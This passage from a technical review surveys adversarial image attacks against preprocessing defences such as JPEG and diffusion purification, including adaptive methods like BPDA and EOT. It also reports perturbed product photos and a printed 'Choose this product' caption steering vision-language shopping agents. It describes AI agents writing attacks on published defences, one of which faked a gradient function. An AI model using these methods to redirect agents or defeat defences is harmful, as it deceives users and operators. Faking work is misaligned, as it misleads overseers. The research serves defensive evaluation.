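Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a smaller set of brightness levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. As in JPEG, the rounding erases some of an attacker's changes and enlarges others. Lowering a pixel from 100 to 92 has no effect, because both values round to 109. Lowering one from 95 to 87 changes the rounded value from 109 to 73, so a change of 8 steps becomes a change of 36.

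Added noise hides differences smaller than itself rather than discarding a particular kind of detail. It also hides the slight changes in a model's scores that many query attacks rely on. Total-variation denoising searches for an image that is close to the original but has a small total difference between neighbouring pixels. This flattens faint texture and keeps strong outlines.

### Attacks that ignore the filter

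Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier of the time, with the fast gradient sign method. They then saved the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 75 and classified them again. Without an attack, the network labelled 58% of the images correctly.

| Perturbation budget | Correct under attack | Correct after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
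|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The steep decline fits the rounding arithmetic, since larger perturbations push more coefficients across a rounding boundary. Dziugaite and her co-authors tested whether any disturbance of the same strength would work as well as JPEG. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled its values randomly among the pixels, and added the result to the attacked image. At the smallest budget, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, so the recovery depends on which details JPEG alters.

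"A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images" suggests a geometric explanation for why compression can undo small adversarial perturbations. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so the network learned only from images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation moves an image out of that set, and compressing it again may move it back. The paper leaves open whether this explanation is correct and concludes that JPEG compression alone cannot remove the security risk.

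Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the JPEG quality setting on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs. They also tested DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Stronger compression reduced the attacks' success up to a point, after which errors rose again, probably because compression itself damaged the images. The steepest improvement against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 came at quality 100, where JPEG rounds very little. Das and colleagues suspect that DeepFool mainly changes the colour channels, which their software shrank at every quality setting.

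Their best results came from a larger system than plain JPEG. They retrained the network at nine quality levels and had all nine versions vote on nine compressed copies of each image, for 81 votes in total. On the small photographs, DeepFool cut the original network's accuracy from 82.9% to 27.4%, while the voting system scored 82.7% on the same images. The fast gradient sign method cut the original network's accuracy to 29.0%, while the voting system scored 79.6%. On road signs, the voting system raised accuracy from 68.2% to 91.7% under DeepFool and from 41.0% to 73.4% under the fast gradient sign method. It lost no accuracy on ordinary images.

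*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reports the broadest of the early tests. They ran four attacks on a ResNet-50 network for ImageNet and compared five defences: JPEG compression at quality 75, reducing brightness to 3 bits, averaging the network's answers over 30 random crops, total-variation denoising and image quilting. The denoiser dropped a random half of the pixels and rebuilt the picture from the rest. Quilting replaced each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with the most similar one from a database of a million clean patches. With the network unchanged, it classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly using crop averaging, and 30–40% using denoising or quilting. Its accuracy with neither attack nor defence was 76%.

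The defences worked much better when Guo and colleagues retrained the network on filtered images while the attacker still used the original network. Quilting then stopped 80–90% of attacks. However, the attacks now had to transfer between networks, so this figure reflects the change of network as well as the filter. In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network and lacked only knowledge of the filter. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak there, and the table shows accuracy with the other three defences. The perturbations' Euclidean length averaged 6% of the image's, slightly less than in one of the paper's examples, which had a budget of about 8/255.

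| Attack | Averaging over crops | Total-variation denoising | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, repeated | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

In all three studies, the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for the filter. Dziugaite and colleagues gave the attacker access to the network but no knowledge of the compression. In the test by Das and colleagues, the attacker targeted only the original network, not the retrained ones. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the attacker never knew the filter, even with access to the retrained network.

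Guo and colleagues doubted median filtering because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They expected random filters without usable gradients to resist attacks better. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient either, but according to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song bypassed the JPEG defence entirely by making JPEG differentiable. The creators of feature squeezing did not consider their filters a reliable defence alone and concentrated on using them to detect attacks, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

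JPEG compression still helps newer networks against attackers who don't account for it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, ran a one-step attack on a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 79.3% without the attack and 23.4% with it, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 10.0% for what appears to be the same attack without compression, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

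Evans and colleagues also compressed images before attacking them instead of after, which made the attacks more effective. They attribute this to compression moving an image closer to the boundary between labels, so that a smaller change is enough to alter its label. At equal budgets, compressing first lowered accuracy under the one-step attack by at most four points on an ordinary network and by seven to nine points on six hardened ones. Compression would probably have caused part of this drop even without an attack. An outsider can exploit the effect only if the service does not compress the image again after receiving it.

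### Query attacks after JPEG

Outsiders usually cannot access the gradients that these attacks relied on. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) considered attackers who can only send images to a model and read its confidence scores. The researchers measured whether the attackers' images still fooled the model after JPEG compression, evaded an automatic detector and looked unaltered to people.

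They compared four attacks:

- SimBA changes one pixel value at a time by a fixed amount and keeps the changes that help.
- SimBA-DCT does the same with cosine patterns like those in JPEG.
- The Square Attack overlays random squares of colour.
- ECLIPSE, the group's own attack, estimates a gradient by querying the model about sampled pixels, blurs the estimate, and changes the image accordingly. A surrogate model helps it choose which pixels to sample.

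Each attack used 150 images and aimed to make a single classifier, ResNet152V2, label photographs of cats as dogs. Panebianco and colleagues counted an image as surviving JPEG if the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. For detection, the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

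| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 confidence | Detection AUC | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

By the strict measure, JPEG disrupted more than four-fifths of the images from every attack. ECLIPSE led the Square Attack by only 28 images to 23, too small a difference to rank one above the other. But JPEG reduced confidence much less for ECLIPSE images, by a median of 0.15 compared with 0.50 for each of the other attacks.

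The paper's conclusion treats the 89% as ECLIPSE's success rate after compression, which is too generous. ECLIPSE stops searching as soon as the model's confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that loses almost 0.3 to compression may be left with little more than 0.2, and the classifier may well return another label. But an image that loses 0.1 fails the strict test and may still be classified as a dog. The true success rate is probably between 19% and 89%. An attacker who kept searching until the confidence was higher would probably lose fewer images to compression, but would need more queries, and ECLIPSE already needed a median of 8,125.

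Panebianco and colleagues attribute the better survival of ECLIPSE and the Square Attack to their coarser perturbations. When they removed the blur from ECLIPSE, survival fell to 0.67%, a single image, according to their table, although their text describes the opposite effect. The SimBA-DCT result is harder to explain, because that attack also works mainly with coarse patterns, yet only two of its images survived. Its perturbations were the least visible of the four, so they may have been too faint to survive the rounding.

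The visibility ratings come from a survey of 127 people from different backgrounds, who scored each image from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). More than half the ratings for SimBA and the Square Attack were 3. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores to every kind of image, including unaltered ones.

Perturbations in the survey images were limited to 0.05, or about 13/255, while the JPEG and detection tests allowed twice as much. The images that survived JPEG may therefore have been easier to notice than those that people rated, and no attack was shown to pass all three tests with the same images. The results also cover only one classifier and one pair of fairly similar animals. Making a classifier mistake a cat for an aeroplane might require a stronger perturbation, with a different chance of surviving compression.

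### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some models need the fine detail that compression discards. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that rely on an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that converts a picture into a compact code and back. A generator's autoencoder usually rebuilds that generator's own pictures more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. The attacker perturbs a fake image to increase this error, which makes the image pass for a photograph.

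The tests used 300 generated images and 100 photographs. Budgets of 3/255 or 4/255 were generally enough to lower the AUC to 0.5 or below. Demchenko and colleagues then compressed or blurred the images, as a website might do after an upload. JPEG compression at quality 90 made attacked fakes slightly easier to detect, but stronger compression harmed the detectors more than it helped. Blur had a similar effect. In general, the attacked fakes still passed for real when compared with photographs processed the same way.

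This is probably because the detectors and the attack both depend on the image's fine detail. One of the three detectors builds on the finding that fine detail has the greatest influence on reconstruction error. A classifier that separates cats from dogs can still use shape when compression removes texture, but these detectors have much less other information to use. A filter that protects an object classifier may therefore be useless or harmful for a model that checks whether an image is authentic.

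### Compression strength and clean cost

Mild JPEG compression may barely weaken an attack. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a visible patch that disrupts models that control a robot from camera images. In two of the four groups of tasks, the patch still succeeded 75–100% of the time at JPEG quality 75 or above. Below a quality of about 50 to 60, its success rate fell to 12% or less in three of the groups. However, an attacker who planned for the compression raised the success rate at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%.

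Strong compression also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. When Evans and colleagues compressed ImageNet images at quality 25, with no attack and no retraining, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 66.3%, and that of ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, fell from 80.0% to 70.7%. The other two networks lost 10 and 13 points. Milder settings can lower accuracy much less, as in the *MissClick* tests. Retraining the network on filtered images can also reduce the loss, but Guo and colleagues' retrained networks still scored 6 to 11 points below the original on ordinary images.

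A service that already compresses uploads gets JPEG's protection against careless attackers without any extra work. Compression works best against faint, fine-grained perturbations and those that barely change the model's answer, and much less well against larger or coarser ones. Lowering the quality to 25 purely as a defence is harder to justify. With ResNet-50, it would cause about 138 extra errors per 1,000 ordinary images. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, it could prevent at most one error, so it makes sense only where attacks are common or a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

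## Attackers who design for the preprocessing

Most of the filters described so far were tested against attacks that did not account for them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the filter, treats it and the model as a single function, f(t(x)), and searches for a perturbation that fools the combination. Blurring and area scaling require no new attack technique, because both compute weighted averages and gradients pass directly through them. Rounding and randomness are harder to overcome, and many proposed defences relied on one or the other.

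### Why rounding and randomness seem to stop the attack

Write u = t(x) for the image after preprocessing. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y),

where J(x) is a table showing how much each processed pixel changes when each original pixel changes slightly. If t rounds its values, a tiny change to x almost never changes u. Every entry in the table is then zero, and so is the whole gradient, however vulnerable the model is. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient has no direction to follow and never leaves its starting point.

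When preprocessing is random, the attacker can still compute a gradient, but it applies to only one random draw. The system makes a new draw each time it processes the image, so a perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the next.

The adversarial examples still exist in both cases, and the defence only disrupts the usual method of finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) names this effect in its title and shows two ways around it.

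### Replacing the blocked step

The attacker can run the real filter to see what the model does, but substitute a smooth function g for the filter when computing the gradient:

∇ₓL ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), with u = t(x).

The simplest choice is g(x) = x. It suits any filter whose output looks much like its input, such as JPEG compression. The attacker computes the gradient at the compressed image and applies it to the original as if no compression had taken place. Researchers call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

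Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had built a closer substitute for JPEG. Every step of the format except rounding already has a usable gradient, so they replaced only the rounding, with

r(v) = ⌊v⌉ + (v − ⌊v⌉)³,

where ⌊v⌉ is the whole number nearest to v. The result never differs from true rounding by more than 1/8, and its slope is 3(v − ⌊v⌉)².

In the earlier JPEG example, a coefficient of 37 with a quantisation step of 16 gave v = 2.31, which true rounding turns into 2 with a slope of zero. The substitute gives 2.03 with a slope of 0.29, so the attacker can see that raising the coefficient will raise the decoded value. Raising it to 41 makes the real encoder round to 3 instead of 2. For a fine-detail coefficient of 2 with a step of 61, the slope is only 0.003. The attack therefore favours coefficients near a rounding boundary, where a small change has a large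 effect, over those that JPEG will set to zero anyway.

Shin and Song tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. Each attack took ten steps with a budget of 7/255 and had to make the network output one particular wrong label out of 1,000. They computed the perturbations with the smooth substitute, then tested them with real JPEG compression in place. The table gives the attack success rates.

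| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four at once | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attacker who ignored JPEG almost never succeeded at quality 25. One who prepared for that quality alone usually succeeded there but failed nearly everywhere else, even with no compression. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a milder form of this weakness in attacks on face recognition. Shin and Song overcame the weakness by attacking all four versions together and giving more weight to those on which the attack was still failing. Their attacker therefore needed to know only that the quality setting was in the usual range.

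JPEG kept some of its value when the attacker could make only smaller changes to each pixel. At JPEG quality 25, the network's accuracy on ordinary images was 60.2%. When any wrong label counted as a success and each pixel could change by at most 1/255, accuracy fell to 52.0% if the attack ignored JPEG and to 27.9% if it covered all four versions. With a limit of 3/255, the attack that covered all four versions reduced accuracy to 10.6%.

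### Averaging over random draws

Against random preprocessing, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average. At each step, the attack draws m random transformations t₁ to tₘ, computes the gradient through each, and follows the mean:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign((1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(xₜ)), y))).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over m random draws of the preprocessing. If five draws give one pixel gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +1, an attacker using only the second or fourth draw would darken the pixel, but one using the mean of +0.6 would brighten it. The random error in the mean is proportional to 1/√m, so 30 draws reduce it to about 18% of the error in a single draw.

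Athalye et al. used this method against the random resizing of Xie et al. and the random transformations of Guo et al. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) lists both attacks as using 1,000 steps with 30 draws each and succeeding 100% of the time.

The attacks worked almost as well when Gao and colleagues repeated them with only one random draw per step. The attack on Guo and colleagues' defence still succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 steps, and the attack on random resizing reached 100% with just 200. Those 200 steps sampled fewer than 2% of the 12,528 arrangements that Xie and colleagues had thought were too many to prepare for. This works because an attack that takes many small steps uses a new draw at each one, so the randomness averages out over the steps.

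Explicit averaging does help attackers when a defence is random enough. BaRT, a defence that combines 25 kinds of transformation with random settings, lasted about three years before researchers broke it with a complicated adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues argue that defending by adding still more randomness has a built-in limit.

### The cost of randomness

Heavy random preprocessing makes an ordinary network less accurate, so developers retrain it on transformed images until it tolerates them. A network that tolerated every transformation perfectly would give the same answer with or without the preprocessing. An attacker could then ignore the preprocessing, which would provide no protection.

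Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The attacker can move the number by ε towards the wrong side, and the defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the first two columns of figures below, and the last column is the product of those two.

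| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, decision boundary refitted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column. The random shift raises it, refitting the classifier removes part of the gain, and a majority vote removes the rest. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the random shift never helps, because the shift alone makes the classifier get more inputs wrong than it "protects" from attack.

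The proof covers only this toy case. In experiments with real photographs, Gao and colleagues also found that networks became less robust when trained to tolerate the randomness. A defence might still gain more than it loses on some task, but to show that, its developers would have to report accuracy over all images and test against an attacker who accounts for the randomness.

### When developers test their own defences

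After 2018, developers increasingly tried to run such tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences that faced an adaptive attack before publication rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They greatly reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they picked from three leading conferences. The 13 were chosen to illustrate different ideas and are not a random sample. Nearly all had come with an adaptive test that the defence appeared to pass.

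One of the exceptions was a preprocessing defence closely related to JPEG. It kept only the strongest cosine patterns in each image, to stop attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Its developers had not tested it against an informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression in a differentiable form and ran a standard attack through it. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

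Another defence made the network's outputs jump abruptly, which made its gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had already undergone adversarial training, which gives some protection by itself, so adding the defence made it less robust.

Sometimes the published figures alone raised suspicion. One paper reported almost 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to half the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. The attack used in the paper had failed to find adversarial examples that had to exist.

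Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques and found that simpler attacks usually worked better than complicated ones. They blame the failures on how developers had tested, for example by reusing an attack designed for an older defence. A developer's own adaptive test therefore gives weaker evidence than an attack by outsiders who want the defence to fail.

### A product photo that steers a shopping agent

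Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested an attack outside image classification, on AI agents that use vision-language models to look at screenshots of a web shop and choose what to buy. A dishonest seller uploads a product photo altered by at most 8/255. The seller controls nothing else on the page, including the photo's position among five products and which competitors appear with it.

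The PRAC attack perturbs the photo so that the photo receives more of the model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the screenshot contributes to each word the model writes. Because the attacker doesn't know the page in advance, PRAC averages over all five positions and keeps replacing the competing products, much as EOT averages over random preprocessing.

Seip and Hein built a mock shop and tested 40 products on 25 page layouts each. The table shows how often each model chose the seller's product. With five products to choose from, a model choosing at random would pick the seller's 20% of the time.

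| Model | Unaltered photo | PRAC, no JPEG | PRAC behind JPEG, quality 75 | PRAC optimised through JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

Ordinary JPEG compression almost cancelled an attack that was not designed to survive it. Seip and Hein then optimised the photo through a differentiable version of JPEG and concluded that compression is not a reliable defence. Their conclusion is fair, since an agent that picks the dishonest seller's product half the time is not safe to use. But compression still helped, because the new attack regained only 44% of the success lost to JPEG on Qwen3-VL and between 17% and 37% on the other models. If compression does not affect how often the agent picks an unaltered photo, the original attack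 redirected about 74 purchases in 100 on Qwen3-VL without JPEG, and the new attack redirected about 34 with it.

A stronger attack might recover more. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a similar shop. The attack allowed visible changes of up to 64/255 and was optimised to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. With JPEG compression at quality 60, or with either of two other mild filters, the agent chose correctly on at most 40.0% of the attacked pages.

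Seip and Hein also object that JPEG changes some pixels by about 100 brightness levels, while the attacker is limited to eight. That limit doesn't apply to the defender. The change matters only if it makes the agent worse at its job, perhaps by blurring small text, and Seip and Hein did not measure whether it does.

Seip and Hein also tested a much cruder attack, which printed "Choose this product" on the photo in a white box. With no compression, Qwen3-VL then chose the product 43.2% of the time and GLM-4.6V 44.0%. Large printed words should survive JPEG fairly well, so on GLM-4.6V a seller facing the filter might do better with a caption than with an optimised perturbation. They consider the caption impractical because human shoppers would notice it, but it takes only a minute to make.

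### Would an attacker know the filter?

An operator can keep the preprocessing secret, and the gap between 21.6% and 53.3% shows how much that secrecy could help. But it may not stay secret for long. Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 49 queries to identify a common resizing setting, and Trail of Bits worked out the scaling in several commercial products from test images.

For products built on open-weight models, much of the preprocessing code is public. Seip and Hein had to rewrite the image processors of three model families so that gradients could pass through, which took programming work but no secret information. PRAC also transferred to models that other developers had adapted from Qwen3-VL, so the attacker needs only the original model. It lost at most about one percentage point on two of the adapted models, but 37 to 46 points on a third, Cosmos-Reason2.

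In such a product, the operator's only secret may be an extra filter and its setting. Because the number of plausible settings is limited, an attacker can prepare for a range of them, as Shin and Song did. Lin and colleagues found that, with JPEG compression at quality 20, adding an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 58.5%. Knowing the exact setting does not always help the attacker more than preparing for a range. In Shin and Song's tests at quality 25, it lowered accuracy to 12.9% instead of 27.9% at the smallest budget, but at 7/255 the attack prepared for the whole range did slightly better.

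Keeping the whole model secret adds a further obstacle, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. PRAC photos had almost no effect on Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. But in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used perturbations computed on open models to make five closed ones describe something the attacker had chosen for 35% to 68% of images. Those images went through whatever preprocessing the closed services apply. The attack was easier than PRAC's because the attacker controlled the whole picture, had twice the budget, and didn't need to make the model act on anything.

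Attackers also have to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. A PRAC photo takes 3,000 optimisation steps, most of them averaged over five page positions. But the seller can test versions privately, upload only the one that works best, and show it to every customer's agent, so the effort per victim could be tiny. Someone who wants to get a single image past a single filter has far less reason to do this work, especially if a cruder trick would succeed.

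### Can AI systems write the attack?

Experts have done much of the work of building adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that these attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all 13 defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise reports that the best method in that period was usually for a person to write attack code for the specific defence.

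Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could take over this job. An agent receives the source code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as tidy teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the research code, broke 30%.

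In the first version of the paper, from a few months earlier, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on research code at the time, got 31 of 51 defences to run in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the reason was almost always a step with no obvious smooth substitute, the same obstacle that rounding presents. One model wrote a made-up gradient function that just returned the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow.

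An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an attacker could afford many failures. The 37% also dates from mid-2025. AI agents have become far better at programming since then, and in 2026 they began to improve on existing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The benchmark result is therefore best read as a minimum for what current systems can do. However, the benchmark assumes that the attacker has the defence's code. An agent attacking a commercial product would first have to identify the preprocessing, although it could run fingerprinting methods like those of Sitawarin and colleagues to do this.

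The argument that attackers will not bother to account for a filter is weaker now that expertise is cheap. Defenders also benefit, since a developer can have an agent attack a new defence for a few dollars before relying on it.

### When the person perturbing the image moves first

In all these cases, the attacker can study the filter before choosing a perturbation. Protective perturbations, which people add to their own pictures so that AI models will fail to describe, edit or animate them, use the same mathematics but reverse this order. The protector must choose the perturbation before posting the picture. Anyone who later wants to use the picture can examine it, try several filters and keep whichever works best, while the protector cannot change the copies already in circulation.

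In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) perturb photographs of people so that vision-language models leave out their age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. On the three open models for which they computed perturbations, mentions of these attributes in image descriptions fell by 59.8% to 85.9%. The model with the largest reduction also became less accurate on unrelated questions about perturbed images, dropping from 60.6% to 45.5%. The effect was much weaker on closed models. Perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 reduced mentions by 24.0% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 21.4% for random noise of the same strength.

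Protection of this kind has to survive the routine processing that weakens attacks not designed for it. *Anti-Prompt* (2026), which protects pictures against being turned into videos, found that cropping, JPEG compression and a cleaning filter weakened both its own perturbations and those of a competing method, though at fairly aggressive settings. *I2V-DETACH* (2026) addresses the same problem by also perturbing the image's cosine coefficients, the values that JPEG rounds, and reports better survival. Both methods are designed with foreseeable filters in mind, as Shin and Song's attack was.

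Deliberate removal of the protection is harder to defend against than ordinary editing. *PREEMPT* (2026), a framework for testing protective perturbations, treats the two as separate questions and concentrates on ordinary editing. Xing and colleagues likewise limit their claims for PrivMark to standard queries and the re-encoding that platforms normally apply. They describe an opponent who optimises against the perturbation as an open problem, and warn that selling PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee would claim more than the tests measured.

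## Diffusion purification and certified noise

Purification discards image detail, as JPEG compression and blurring do, but then uses a generative model to fill in a plausible replacement. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. These purifiers have protected better than simple filters against attackers who did not expect them, but they are slow, and their measured protection has shrunk as researchers learned to attack them properly. A related method, randomised smoothing, gives a guarantee that no attack can break, but only for very small perturbations.

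### Adding noise and taking it away

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to ordinary pictures and have a network learn to estimate that noise. An image generator starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this process into a defence called DiffPure. It starts from the incoming image x and adds a limited amount of noise:

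xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z,

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise level t runs from 0, which leaves the image untouched, to 1, which leaves practically nothing but noise, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 along the way. DiffPure then removes the noise step by step, as a generator would, and passes the resulting picture to the classifier. The diffusion model learns from ordinary pictures alone, so an operator can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining either one.

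Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the formula becomes roughly xₜ = 0.95x + 0.32z. An attacker's change of 8 brightness levels is 0.063 on that scale, and the formula shrinks it to 0.059. The noise at any single pixel is typically more than five times that size.

The attacker does much better over the whole image, because the small changes add up while random noise mostly cancels out. Measured along the attacker's pattern, across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the perturbation has a strength of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3, which is roughly ten times the noise's strength of 0.32. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but they still differ at the noise levels DiffPure uses. The defence also requires the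 denoising network to be unaffected by the attacker's pattern, and an attacker can search for patterns that do affect it.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but too much erases the subject of the picture. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) shows a diffusion model of the kind used in DiffPure restoring a noisy photograph of a panda. As the noise level rises, the bamboo stick becomes hard to make out and eventually the panda is unrecognisable, though the denoiser may still produce a convincing picture of something else.

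The best noise level depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues used 0.15 for ImageNet, but 0.4 and 0.5 for portraits where the classifier only had to decide whether the person wore glasses. Lin and colleagues measured the trade-off in their mock web shop, using 200 ordinary pages to measure the loss in clean performance and 60 attacked pages to measure robust accuracy. The attackers did not know about the purifier.

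| Noise level t | Clean cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The robust accuracies at the three highest levels are too close to rank with only 60 pages, but the loss of clean accuracy almost quadruples between 0.2 and 0.4. Very low levels also have a drawback, because a shorter diffusion process makes it easier for the attacker to compute gradients, according to *DiffAttack* (2023).

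### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

An informed attacker needs the gradient through the whole purifier, which may run its network a hundred or more times per image. Storing every intermediate result exhausts a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward. Against attacks with a budget of 8/255, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.4 points above the best comparable adversarially trained network that used no extra data.

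Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that numerical errors in the adjoint method had misdirected the attack. They approximated the long denoising process with fewer steps so that the gradient would fit in memory. Under the same attack, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs, a drop of 27.5 points due to the better gradient alone.

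Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the approximation. Their software saves the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest when it is needed for the gradient. This keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time. The table gives DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier. Each study attacked about 510 images.

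| Test | How the attacker obtained the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact gradient through every step | 42.75% |

With samples of this size, each figure is uncertain by about four points either way, so the difference between the last two results is small. Most of the correction came in 2023. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar decline in another re-evaluation, from the original 71.29% to 51.13% with Lee and Kim's method and to 45.83% with its own.

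On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from the published 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another. They attacked only 100 images, so these results are uncertain by eight or nine percentage points.

An attacker can defeat JPEG compression by assuming that it leaves the image unchanged, but the same assumption fails against diffusion purification. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under such an attack. Another purifier, GDMP, steers the rebuilt picture towards the incoming one to preserve detail, which also rebuilds the perturbation. The strongest steering raised accuracy on ordinary images from 87.70% to 93.75% and hardly changed the result under the weak attack, but it lowered robust accuracy under the better attack from 38.44% to 6.88%.

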